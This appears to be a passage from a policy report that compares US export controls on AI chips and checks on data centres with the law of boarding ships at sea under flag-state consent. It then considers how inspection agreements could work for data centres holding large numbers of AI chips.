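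Being placed on the Unverified List is mostly a nuisance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List* explains that a listed company can no longer use licence exceptions, and that sellers must obtain a signed statement from it even for goods that need no licence. The Entity List is far worse, since BIS generally presumes that it will refuse licences for companies on it.

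The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the deadlines when it added 31 Chinese parties, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, to the Unverified List. BIS wrote in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) that it had been unable to complete satisfactory checks on any of them for reasons outside the US government's control. Matthew Axelrod, then its top enforcement official, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022) that a host government's obstruction could put a company on either list.

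The policy is harsh because a company willing to admit inspectors can still lose its supplies. But it gives companies a strong reason to lobby their own government, and it seems to have had some effect. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports that BIS later took 27 parties off the Unverified List after verifying them. China kept bargaining over access, though. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023) reported that American officials were still setting out what they expected from end-use checks when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited in August 2023.

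The deadlines are also much too long for a training run. Suppose BIS requests a check on day 10 of a 29-day run and the host government doesn't answer. BIS would start the first listing on day 70 and the second no earlier than day 130. By then the same chips could have finished three more runs of that size.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but for several years they appeared free to rent them abroad. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

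BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their parents, have headquarters in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

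The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The multiplication by bits keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758 chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* works out the equivalent for newer hardware:

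| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

TPP measures speed, so the rule has no direct equivalent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the useful rate of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 758 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in 38 days. The rule therefore starts to apply at a very low level by the standards of frontier training.

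The limit applies to the computing power that the restricted companies can use, regardless of the building's size. An operator with 100,000 chips stays under the limit if it rents only 700 H100s to Chinese customers. It can't avoid the limit by dividing a larger contract between two halls, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Holland & Knight describes these as sites connected physically or digitally to work as one pool.

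A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and connect them with its own software. The sites would probably count as linked if the chips worked as one pool, but each operator would see an order below the limit. The licence duty depends on what the supplier knows, and the supplier might not know that the sites are connected.

BIS tries to deal with ignorance by requiring a company that sells chips to a data centre to obtain details of how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. The IAEA's Board similarly treated the inability to verify in North Korea as a problem in itself, but under the BIS rule the consequence comes before the chips are delivered.

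The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre first serves only local hospitals and later rents the same chips to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within the country, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this duty can fall on an operator that did not help import the hardware. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about the duty in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

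Data centres that were already selling this much computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale point out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. They also question whether BIS has the legal authority for everything in the rule. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services, which Congress has not passed.

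The rule appears to give American officials no right to enter data centres. The account in National Law Review (2026) covers licences, customer screening, record-keeping, notices and monthly reports, but mentions no power of inspection. BIS decides on applications case by case, so it could make a visit a condition of a particular licence. It could also request an ordinary end-use check, which would depend on the host, as such checks usually do. But the rule removed the only authorisation designed around on-site reviews of data centres and replaced it mainly with paperwork that passes from tenant to operator to supplier.

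All of those parties could miss a false customer list. The screening works best against companies that have something to lose in the United States, and a shell company with one contract and no other business has much less to lose. BIS can punish the first kind of company without visiting it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei.

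### Gulf deals, sales to China and the Chip Security Act

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS would monitor compliance.

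Each allotment is about 157 times the limit in the November 2026 rule. Even if each chip did only twice the useful work of an H100, 35,000 of them would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just over four days.

The public does not know what the requirements are. They may include inspections, or they may call only for basic physical security and quarterly reporting. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the possibility of publicising them as part of a clearer roadmap for Gulf exports. Secrecy is useful if the terms describe how a site guards its chips, but it also means that no other host state can copy them and that nobody outside the two governments and the companies can tell whether BIS is enforcing them.

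*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), in force since 10 July 2026, then allowed Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The Emirates has at least accepted a permanent BIS export control officer, who works with the local authorities and has an interest in where the chips go. But when BIS stopped requiring a licence for each sale, it gave up a convenient chance to set conditions.

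It kept some leverage over two of the approved companies, G42 and Core42. If they do not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must reapply to keep their status. If they do become American, the United States will be their home state and can order them to produce records wherever their data centres are. Such an order might be more useful than an agreed site visit, at least for finding out who rented the chips.

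Approval also doesn't exempt anyone from BIS's controls on particular uses. The limit of 12 million TPP is part of these controls, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence to rent more than this to a Chinese developer.

Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under conditions that it can largely check domestically. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its customers, and an independent laboratory must test the product in the United States before export. The test can confirm that the chip is no faster than the seller claims. After export, oversight of the chip depends on the buyer's screening and, if the Ministry of Commerce permits it, an end-use check.

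The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require a mechanism for tracking the location of exported advanced chips, adding a check that doesn't depend on a visit. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, and a companion version went into the Senate's annual defence bill. The Act was not law in early December 2026, when Congress was still debating which chip controls to include in the defence bill.

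The chip industry opposes the Chip Security Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and warned that a rushed mandate could damage trust in American chips. Tests can settle the technical complaint, but the concern about trust is harder to dismiss, since a foreign buyer may reasonably wonder what else a chip could report to the US government.

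### Malaysia and Megaspeed

Malaysia's recent experience shows that a host state's right to inspect its own data centres is of little use when the state lacks basic information and waits for someone else to complain.

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced AI chips of American origin. The rule does not create a register of the chips that stay in Malaysia or of the customers who use them from abroad.

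Malaysian authorities have made verification visits, but in November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said no foreign government had made a formal request. Singapore has complained that the United States gives it limited assistance. These positions suggest a stalemate in which the host country waits for a request, while the supplier country, which has the sales data and intelligence, doesn't share enough for the host to act.

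Instead, the United States acted on its own in November, blacklisting a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several entities affiliated with Megaspeed International, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. American officials had reportedly wanted to list Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, for some time, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS can list a company without a court finding that it broke the law. A listing can stop future deliveries to the company, but it doesn't give Malaysian officials information about which halls to visit or what to look for there.

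The same month, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, product, quantity and date. The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or further listings if countries tolerate evasion.

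On 1 December Johari told Parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said. Customs officials needed the names to create records and monitor whether anyone later shipped the equipment elsewhere.

The monthly reports are due on the first business day of the following month. If the duty began when the rule did, BIS had the first reports by the day Johari spoke, and they contained much of the information he was asking for. The reports cover only new transactions with American-owned recipients, but licence applications should identify the other new buyers. The US government is therefore building a list of chips in Malaysia that the Malaysian government doesn't have, while warning host countries against tolerating evasion. Commercial confidentiality may explain some of the reluctance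 to share, but it is a poor reason to withhold the names from Malaysia, because only the Malaysian government can send the police.

Malaysia also plans to collect the information itself. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Import records would supply much of the missing register. Power figures would be less useful for finding a forbidden customer, because 758 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw only about a megawatt, or 1% of the supply of a 100-megawatt site. Malaysia would need rental contracts and usage logs to find that customer, and it could demand them under its own law.

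### What a supplier cannot reach

This kind of access is one-way. American officials can ask to see a data hall in Johor, but Malaysian officials gain no right to see one in Texas. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes that the November rule does not cover computing rented from data centres inside the United States. Unlike a party to New START, a chip buyer gets only chips in return, not inspection visits, and it may accept these terms only as long as it can't get similar chips elsewhere.

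Defenders of these conditions can fairly argue that nobody has to buy American hardware and that a state may set terms for goods it could refuse to sell. But a country that wants a competitive AI industry has few alternatives, and it has no say when the United States changes the terms. A treaty can also be unfair, but one party usually can't change it suddenly on its own. Over two years the United States created an inspection programme for data centres, split it in two, stopped enforcing the new version and abolished it. In November 2026 BIS also announced that some remote access that companies had thought lawful had broken its rules since 2023.

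Chips outside the supplier's control are a bigger problem. Huawei's data centre at Horinger is large enough for training runs above the EU's threshold, and buyers of Huawei's chips have made no commitments to Washington. Smuggled American chips are legally subject to the rules, but the people running them never agreed to inspections and have strong reason to hide. Strict conditions may make this worse by encouraging buyers to choose chips that don't require inspections. Johari reassured data centre operators that the restrictions affected only the most advanced American chips and that projects could go ahead with others.

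Even where the supplier has complete control, the United States mostly checks who uses the chips and is much less interested in what they train. An American developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three days without breaking the November rule, and the monthly report would show only that someone had bought the chips. To verify a limit on training, the United States would have to ask about the runs themselves, as it began to do with the half-yearly reports of 2024. It would also have to apply the same limit to its own companies, because other governments would be unlikely to accept it otherwise.

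The United States also buys chips from abroad, so its suppliers could in theory demand checks of their own. TSMC, the main maker of advanced AI chips, is Taiwanese, and Taiwan could demand access to American data centres as a condition of export. It is very unlikely to do so, because it relies on the United States for arms.

With little extra effort, the United States could make its own checks less one-sided by inviting host-country officials on every visit and leaving them a copy of the findings, including the list of chips. This would give the host a reason to admit the inspectors and a record to use when it inspects the site itself.

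## How ships are boarded with the flag state's consent

A naval officer who suspects a foreign merchant ship of carrying missile parts needs permission to search it, normally from the flag state, where the owner has registered the ship. This is true even if the ship is hundreds of miles from any country's territory. The officer lacks the bargaining power of a state that supplies chips, which can demand inspections because buyers want its chips. Since 2002, governments have argued in detail over how quickly a flag state must reply to a request and how to treat a failure to reply.

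### Who has authority over a ship

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) sets the basic rules. A coastal state's power over a foreign ship grows as the ship comes closer. Ports count as internal waters, where the state has much the same authority as on land, so its officials can inspect a merchant ship there without asking the flag state. In the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, foreign ships may pass through as long as they don't threaten the state's peace, good order or security. Farther out, the coastal state keeps some powers, for example over fishing.

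On the high seas, only the flag state has jurisdiction. IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions* reprints this part of the convention. Article 92 requires a ship to sail under one flag only, and Article 110 lets a foreign warship board without permission if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things:

- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- It is engaged in the slave trade.
- It is making illegal radio or television broadcasts, and the warship's own state has jurisdiction over them.
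- It has no nationality.
- It has the same nationality as the warship, despite flying another flag or none.

The boarding officers must check the ship's documents first and may search further only if they are still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is due compensation for any loss.

Missiles and nuclear material are not on the list. A right to board a ship also does not always include a right to seize it. Article 105 lets any state seize a pirate ship and have its own courts decide the penalties, but the convention has no matching rule for a ship without nationality.

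### The So San

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. It belonged to North Korea and was registered in Cambodia, but it flew no flag. Dunne writes in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2013) that the Spanish acted at the United States' request and boarded the ship as stateless. They found 15 Scud missiles, with warheads and fuel, under bags of cement.

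Yemen turned out to have bought the missiles. According to *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, the cargo broke no national or international law, and none of the three countries involved belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. The ship went on to Yemen and delivered the missiles.

Dunne, a former British customs official, doubts that even the search was lawful. If the Spanish boarded the ship to find out its nationality, they had little reason to search under the cement. He calls this the "broken tail light" approach, after the police officer who stops a car for a minor fault to look in the boot.

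In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an informal partnership to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related technology. NTI counts 112 member states. Dunne points out that membership gives them no new legal power to board ships. Shulman (2006) reports in *The Proliferation Security Initiative and the Evolution of the Law* that John Bolton, the American official who designed PSI, at first justified it as collective self-defence but dropped the argument after other core members failed to endorse it. The United States therefore had to get flag states to agree to boardings.

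### Two hours or four

The United States sought boarding agreements with the states where ships are registered. NTI's account lists eleven: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Croatia, Cyprus, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Panama, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The U.S. Department of State's *Ship Boarding Agreements* describes them as modelled on earlier arrangements against drug smuggling. According to the Arms Control Association, Liberia and Panama together had nearly 6,500 oceangoing ships in 2004.

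The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) sets out the procedure in full. When American officers want to board a Marshall Islands ship, it works like this:

1. They meet the ship outside every state's territorial sea and have reasonable grounds to suspect that it is carrying weapons of mass destruction or related goods.
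2. The United States sends the Marshall Islands' maritime administrator the ship's name, its position, its ports of origin and destination, and the basis for the suspicion. An oral request is enough if a written one follows.
3. The administrator acknowledges the request immediately, which starts a four-hour clock, and checks whether the ship is on the register.
4. If it is, the Marshall Islands can let the Americans search it, send its own officers, join the Americans in a search or refuse.
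5. If nobody responds within the four hours, the Americans may board, read the documents, question the people on board and search the ship.
6. The Americans report what they found. If they have permission to detain the ship and find evidence of weapons trafficking, they hold it until the administrator sends instructions.

The deemed consent in step 5, which applies when the administrator doesn't reply, covers boarding and searching the ship but not detaining it. If a search team finds a warhead in the fifth hour, it still seems to need an answer from the administrator before it can detain the ship under the agreement.

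The four-hour limit has a flaw too, because it runs from when the flag state acknowledges the request, not when the United States sends it. An administrator who never acknowledged a request would break the agreement but might also keep the four hours from starting. To prevent this, the agreement requires both sides to keep a contact point that can handle requests at any time.

A freighter moving at 15 knots covers 60 nautical miles in four hours. If it is less than 60 nautical miles from a territorial sea when the four hours begin, it can get there before silence counts as consent, and the agreement's procedure for the high seas no longer applies. According to the Arms Control Association, Liberia and Panama accepted a two-hour limit, which halves the distance to 30 nautical miles.

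Even after a successful search, the flag state has the primary right to seize the cargo and prosecute the crew, but it can waive that right and let American law apply. The waiver can be oral at first, so the flag state might give it by phone while the ship is still under guard.

For Liberian ships, the phone call goes to the registry operator LISCR, a private firm headquartered in Virginia, which gives consent as Liberia's agent, according to MarineLink. This is a strange way to exercise sovereignty, but LISCR can probably answer quickly because it has the ship's file. A further agreement extends cooperation beyond weapons, letting American and Liberian officials travel on each other's vessels for joint operations against smuggling, piracy and illegal fishing (allAfrica, *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*, 2026).

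### Silence under the 2005 protocol

The United States also sought a rule that would apply to states other than its bilateral partners. *International Crimes Conventions and the Safety and Security of Maritime Navigation* (Beckman, 2026) reports speculation in 2001 that it wanted a right to board, without the flag state's consent, ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. After more than three years of negotiation, it got a procedure for requesting that consent.

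The *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, sets out that procedure. The protocol makes it a crime to knowingly transport biological, chemical or nuclear weapons by ship, with exceptions for some nuclear trade. A state that suspects such a crime asks the flag state to confirm the ship's registration and then to authorise a boarding. The flag state has the same four choices as under the Marshall Islands agreement, but silence normally counts as a refusal because boarding requires express authorisation.

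A flag state can change this for its own ships by notifying the organisation that four hours without a response counts as consent, or that it consents in advance to every boarding under the protocol. It can withdraw either notice at any time. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, reproduces the declarations that parties made on joining, and none of them gives either kind of consent. Some states may have notified the organisation separately, but there is no sign that many have.

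Denmark's declaration limits the effect of its consent. If Denmark authorises a boarding, it promises only not to complain that the other state has infringed its sovereignty, and its officials cannot authorise that state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf. The protocol otherwise lets a flag state hand over jurisdiction if its own law allows. Drafters of an AI inspection agreement would also need to specify what a government's consent covers, because a government might let foreign inspectors look at a data centre but object to their taking a server out of the country.

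The protocol also makes boarding states liable for damage if their suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them. The flag state isn't liable merely for consenting. This rule is sensible because the flag state can agree quickly without paying for another state's mistake, and the boarding state has a reason to check its evidence.

About 55 states have joined the protocol. Beckman names Panama, the Marshall Islands and Greece among the major flag states that have joined, and says that no Asian state has. The Treaty Database lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Iraq and Kazakhstan as parties, so he presumably means the east and south of the continent. China, Japan, India, Singapore, Liberia and North Korea have not joined. The protocol therefore can't help with many of the ships that an American or European navy would most want to search.

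### When the flag state refuses

If the flag state refuses consent under these agreements, the ship can normally sail on until it enters the waters of a state willing to search it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874* made it harder to refuse searches of ships carrying North Korean cargo. The Council adopted it on 12 June 2009, 18 days after a North Korean nuclear test.

The resolution calls on states to inspect ships on the high seas, with the flag state's consent, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the cargo is banned. If the flag state doesn't consent, it must direct the ship to "an appropriate and convenient port" for inspection by the local authorities. States must seize and dispose of any banned goods they find, and report flag states that don't cooperate to the Council's sanctions committee. They must also stop their companies from refuelling North Korean ships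 that they reasonably suspect of carrying banned cargo, except for humanitarian needs.

The resolution deals with much of what went wrong on the So San. It bans nearly all North Korean arms exports, so the missiles would no longer be a lawful cargo. Cambodia would have to agree to a search or send the ship to port. Dunne cautions that boarding and seizure would be justified only if Cambodia had put the resolutions into its own law.

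The duty still falls on the flag state, and if it neither agrees to a search nor sends the ship to port, the resolution doesn't authorise anyone to board by force. North Korea would therefore have to order a ship flying its own flag to port. The resolution also doesn't specify who decides which port is appropriate, so a flag state could choose one where officials won't search thoroughly.

Some critics thought the resolution went too far, and the Nautilus Institute's *UNSC Anti-North Korea Resolution a Recipe for Conflict?* (2009) warned that the inspections could lead to a clash. The first test came within days, when an American destroyer began following the Kang Nam 1, a North Korean freighter that officials suspected of taking arms to Myanmar. Nobody boarded the freighter, and it returned to North Korea without a clash. The refuelling ban and the prospect of a search on arrival may have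 been enough to make the ship turn back, though North Korea never explained the decision.

### The BBC China

Inspectors can sometimes avoid asking the flag state for consent by persuading the owner to bring the ship to them. In October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned ship registered in Antigua and Barbuda, was carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. American and British intelligence had been tracking the shipment. The German government asked the owner to divert the ship to Taranto, in Italy, where officials removed the parts. Two months later Libya announced it would give up its nuclear weapons programme.

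American officials presented the interception as an early success for PSI. John Wolf, then the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, later said it resulted from a separate effort against the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had supplied the parts.

Wolf's version is more convincing, at least on the law. The owner could already tell its ship where to go, and Italy could already search a ship in an Italian port. PSI's defenders can reply that Germany and Italy were founding members and may have cooperated more readily because of it. There is no good way to test this. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) cites early criticism that the initiative's effectiveness would be difficult to measure.

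The BBC China case was more typical than the So San. Dunne finds that most PSI interceptions happen in port, under customs law, and that boarding a ship in international waters is one of the least likely scenarios. Few states have a navy capable of such boardings, and even fewer want to use their navy for them.

### Ships with no flag to ask

A ship without nationality has no flag state, so a navy needs no flag state's consent to board it. Under the Marshall Islands agreement, the administrator can leave a ship in this position by replying that it isn't on the register. A ship that uses two flags for convenience can also lose a flag state's protection, since Article 92 lets other states treat it as stateless.

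These rules have become important because of the ageing tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil despite Western sanctions. Some sail under flags they have no right to fly. In September 2025 French forces boarded the Boracay off France's Atlantic coast. The tanker was supposedly registered in Benin, and Estonia had detained it in April, under another name, for sailing without a valid flag. French prosecutors charged the captain with refusing to obey orders, but the ship sailed again within days.

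The United States went further in December 2025, when its forces seized the tanker Skipper near Venezuela under a warrant from an American court. The ship was flying the flag of Guyana, whose government said the ship wasn't registered there.

Later that month the US Coast Guard tried to stop another tanker, the Bella 1, which fled into the Atlantic. During the chase the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull. Russia registered the ship as the Marinera and asked the Americans to stop chasing it. The Americans seized it on 7 January 2026, maintaining that it was stateless.

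Article 92 prohibits a ship from changing its flag during a voyage "save in the case of a real transfer of ownership or change of registry". Russia could argue that such a change had taken place. The United States replies that the ship had no valid flag when the Coast Guard first approached, so there was no registry to change from. Both readings are possible, and the exception is so broad that the rule does little to stop an owner from seeking another state's protection during a chase.

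It is also unclear how much a navy may do aboard a stateless ship. American courts have generally held that any state may apply its law to such a ship. Many lawyers elsewhere think a state needs some further connection, such as a treaty or a crime against its own law. France's treatment of the Boracay was closer to this second view, and the ship kept its cargo, as the So San had.

### Registries that sell flags

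Many owners register their ships abroad, under what critics call flags of convenience, because the fees, taxes or rules suit them better. The Law of the Sea convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the term. Mongolia, which has no coast, has a ship registry and a PSI boarding agreement.

The convention also requires flag states to inspect their ships regularly and make sure the officers are qualified. If a flag state neglects this, another state can report the problem to it, and the flag state must investigate. This remedy is weak because it relies on a negligent registry to investigate itself. Registries earn their money from shipowners, who can move to a cheaper or more lenient competitor if a registry becomes too strict.

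Port inspections make up for part of this. Port states work together through regional agreements, such as the Paris MoU for Europe and the North Atlantic and the Tokyo MOU for Asia and the Pacific. Their inspectors check foreign ships against international safety and pollution rules and can detain a dangerous ship until the owner fixes it. The Paris MoU (2025) plans to make more use of data from other regional agreements, which would make it harder for owners to escape a ship's poor record by moving the ship to another region.

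The Tokyo MOU's *Flag performance list 2025* gives the number of inspections and detentions for each flag from 2023 to 2025. Dividing one by the other gives these rates:

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | 718 | 38 | 5.3% |
| Panama | 26,416 | 1,198 | 4.5% |
| United Kingdom | 383 | 14 | 3.7% |
| Liberia | 13,683 | 476 | 3.5% |
| United States | 179 | 6 | 3.4% |
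| Malta | 2,824 | 84 | 3.0% |
| Bahamas | 2,029 | 53 | 2.6% |
| Japan | 625 | 15 | 2.4% |

All eight are on the high-performance list. Liberia's rate is slightly below Britain's, and Panama's 1,198 detentions are well under the 1,780 that would have removed it from the list. The usual complaint about flags of convenience is therefore too broad. The largest open registries seem to keep their ships in decent condition, probably because a detention costs the owner money and a bad record attracts more inspections.

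Port safety inspectors check lifeboats, engines and certificates, and have no particular reason to open a crate of centrifuge parts. Customs officers can open it, but only if someone has told them which of several thousand containers to search. Ships can also avoid strict ports. A tanker that trades only between countries that want its oil shipped may never be inspected by anyone willing to stop it.

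## How data centres differ from ships, and what changes when computing moves

A tanker's owner can avoid strict inspectors by trading between other countries. A data centre can't move, so its owner chooses the inspectors when choosing where to build, and the host state's police can then reach the site whenever the law allows. But a trained model is easier to move than a ship, because it can be sent over a network.

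| | Merchant ship | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Moves between ports, coastal waters and the high seas | Stays at one address |
| Governing law | The flag state's, plus the coastal or port state's closer to land | The host state's, unless it has agreed otherwise |
| Chance of meeting it outside any territory | High on a long voyage | None |
| Time before evidence disappears | Usually until the next port | Minutes for weights and logs, much longer for installed chips |
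| Who else has a claim | Shipowner, charterer, cargo owner | Operator, tenant, their home states, supplier state |
| What a search can find | The cargo and its papers | Chips, wiring, power records and any surviving logs |
| Remote use by a tenant abroad | Hardly any, since someone has to load and collect the cargo | Normal, and the tenant may never enter the country |

### Which boarding rules work on land

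Interception on the high seas has no equivalent for data centres. If a flag state refuses a boarding, the ship still has to call at a port eventually, and the port state may be more cooperative. A data centre stays in its host state, so no other state can later permit an inspection that the host has refused.

A host state can carry out a search much more easily than a flag state. Liberia is unlikely to have officers in the Arabian Sea, but Portugal has police within driving distance of Sines. The Marshall Islands agreement lets the flag state answer an American request by sending its own officers, which is seldom practical in mid-ocean but would probably be the best option for a data centre. The host's officials would search under their own law, and foreign inspectors would accompany them to tell them what to look for and check that they looked.

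Deemed consent can carry over to data centres with some changes. At sea, the boarding party is usually nearby when the flag state's four hours to reply run out, but data centre inspectors may still be waiting for visas. The guards also have no reason to take a foreigner's word that a ministry failed to reply. For inspectors to get in without a reply, the host would need a law ordering operators to admit them after the deadline, and the inspectors would need to be in the country already. The time limit should run from when the inspecting state sends its request, not from when the host acknowledges it.

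Four hours is short compared with nearly any large training run but long enough to delete logs, so an order to preserve evidence would be a better first step than entry. Copying a model's weights abroad, unlike unloading a missile from a ship, leaves the original on the site's drives until someone deletes it. If a request automatically obliged the operator to keep its logs and saved copies of the model, inspectors could arrive a week later and still learn something. An operator complicit in the violation would ignore the order, so it would work best where the operator only rents out the chips and has no stake in the tenant's project.

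Agreements signed in advance carry over best from ships to data centres, partly because an inspecting state wouldn't need many. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found that six large cloud companies rented out AI chips in only 30 countries in October 2023, counting Hong Kong separately. Outside the United States and China, only 15 countries offered the A100, which was then one generation behind Nvidia's best chip. The count leaves out private clusters and is now old (it shows no AI chips for rent in the Emirates), but a state could probably still cover most large sites abroad with a few dozen agreements, compared with the eleven the United States signed for ships.

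Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe a proposal equivalent to inspection on entry to port, in which regulators would check compliance when a customer's code and data arrive at a data centre. An operator could refuse to start a job of more than, say, 10²⁵ FLOP until the tenant showed a permit. But the operator would mostly be relying on the tenant's own description of the job, much as a customs officer relies on a cargo manifest until someone opens the container. A tenant could also take the job to a more lenient country, as tankers go to more lenient ports, although a developer who needs 100,000 chips has far fewer options than a tanker that can use hundreds of ports.

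### Chips on the way to a data centre

Ship rules apply directly to chips while they are being carried by sea. On the high seas, the ship's flag state has authority over them, as it does over any other cargo. Ten thousand H100s, mounted eight to a server, would weigh roughly 200 tonnes with packing and fill about a dozen 40-foot containers.

A navy would have a weak legal case for stopping a shipment of AI chips on the high seas. Carrying chips isn't one of the five grounds for boarding a ship without permission, and the 2005 protocol and the American boarding agreements would help only if the chips were meant for a weapons programme. Otherwise, the navy would need the flag state's permission, which the state could refuse. Even if a search found the chips, the navy might have to let them go, as happened with the So San's cargo, because a shipment that breaks American export law can be legal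 for the buyer and the flag state.

Ports are more useful because customs officers can open containers there under their own law. Malaysia already requires a permit to tranship advanced American AI chips. Many AI servers travel by air, which also makes inspection easier because aircraft have to land. Article 16 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, lets a state search another member's aircraft on landing or departure without the consent of the state where the aircraft is registered.

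Chips are also easier to count in a crate than in a running data hall. They are switched off, packed together and listed on an invoice, so an officer can read the serial numbers without interrupting any computing. A search at this stage can't find a training run because none has happened yet, but it can produce a list of chips and a delivery address. Malaysia's trade minister lacked this information in December 2026.

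### How a building gets something like a flag

A ship gets its flag through registration, and a building can get a similar legal status if the host state promises to keep its own officials out and let another state's law apply inside.

Estonia was the first country to arrange this. After large cyberattacks in 2007, it wanted copies of its essential records somewhere safe, and in June 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg. The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) makes the Estonian rooms inviolable, so no Luxembourg official may enter without approval from Estonia's representative. Luxembourg may presume approval only in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data count as state archives, which nobody may search or seize.

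The Luxembourg government states in its explanatory note that the site isn't legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't apply to it. The treaty covering the site also gives no immunity to people. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* includes Kurbalija's objection that the popular name misleads the public, because a backup facility doesn't represent or negotiate for anyone. He is right about the name, but it matters more to an inspector that the site is closed to entry than that it has no diplomatic role.

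Suppose Estonia put 10,000 H100s in those rooms and started a forbidden training run. Article 7 prohibits any use that is incompatible with the treaty's purpose or with international law, so Estonia would be in breach. But the article doesn't give Luxembourg a right to enter and check. Luxembourg could negotiate and then go to arbitration, where each side has two months just to appoint an arbitrator. It could also end the treaty with 24 months' notice, during which the chips could finish about 25 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. When the treaty ended, Luxembourg would still have to return the equipment and data to Estonia.

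The terms are not a concern in Luxembourg, where Estonia keeps a backup of ten datasets, according to e-Estonia (2020), the Estonian government's information service. They would be dangerous only if another country copied them for a site with tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law

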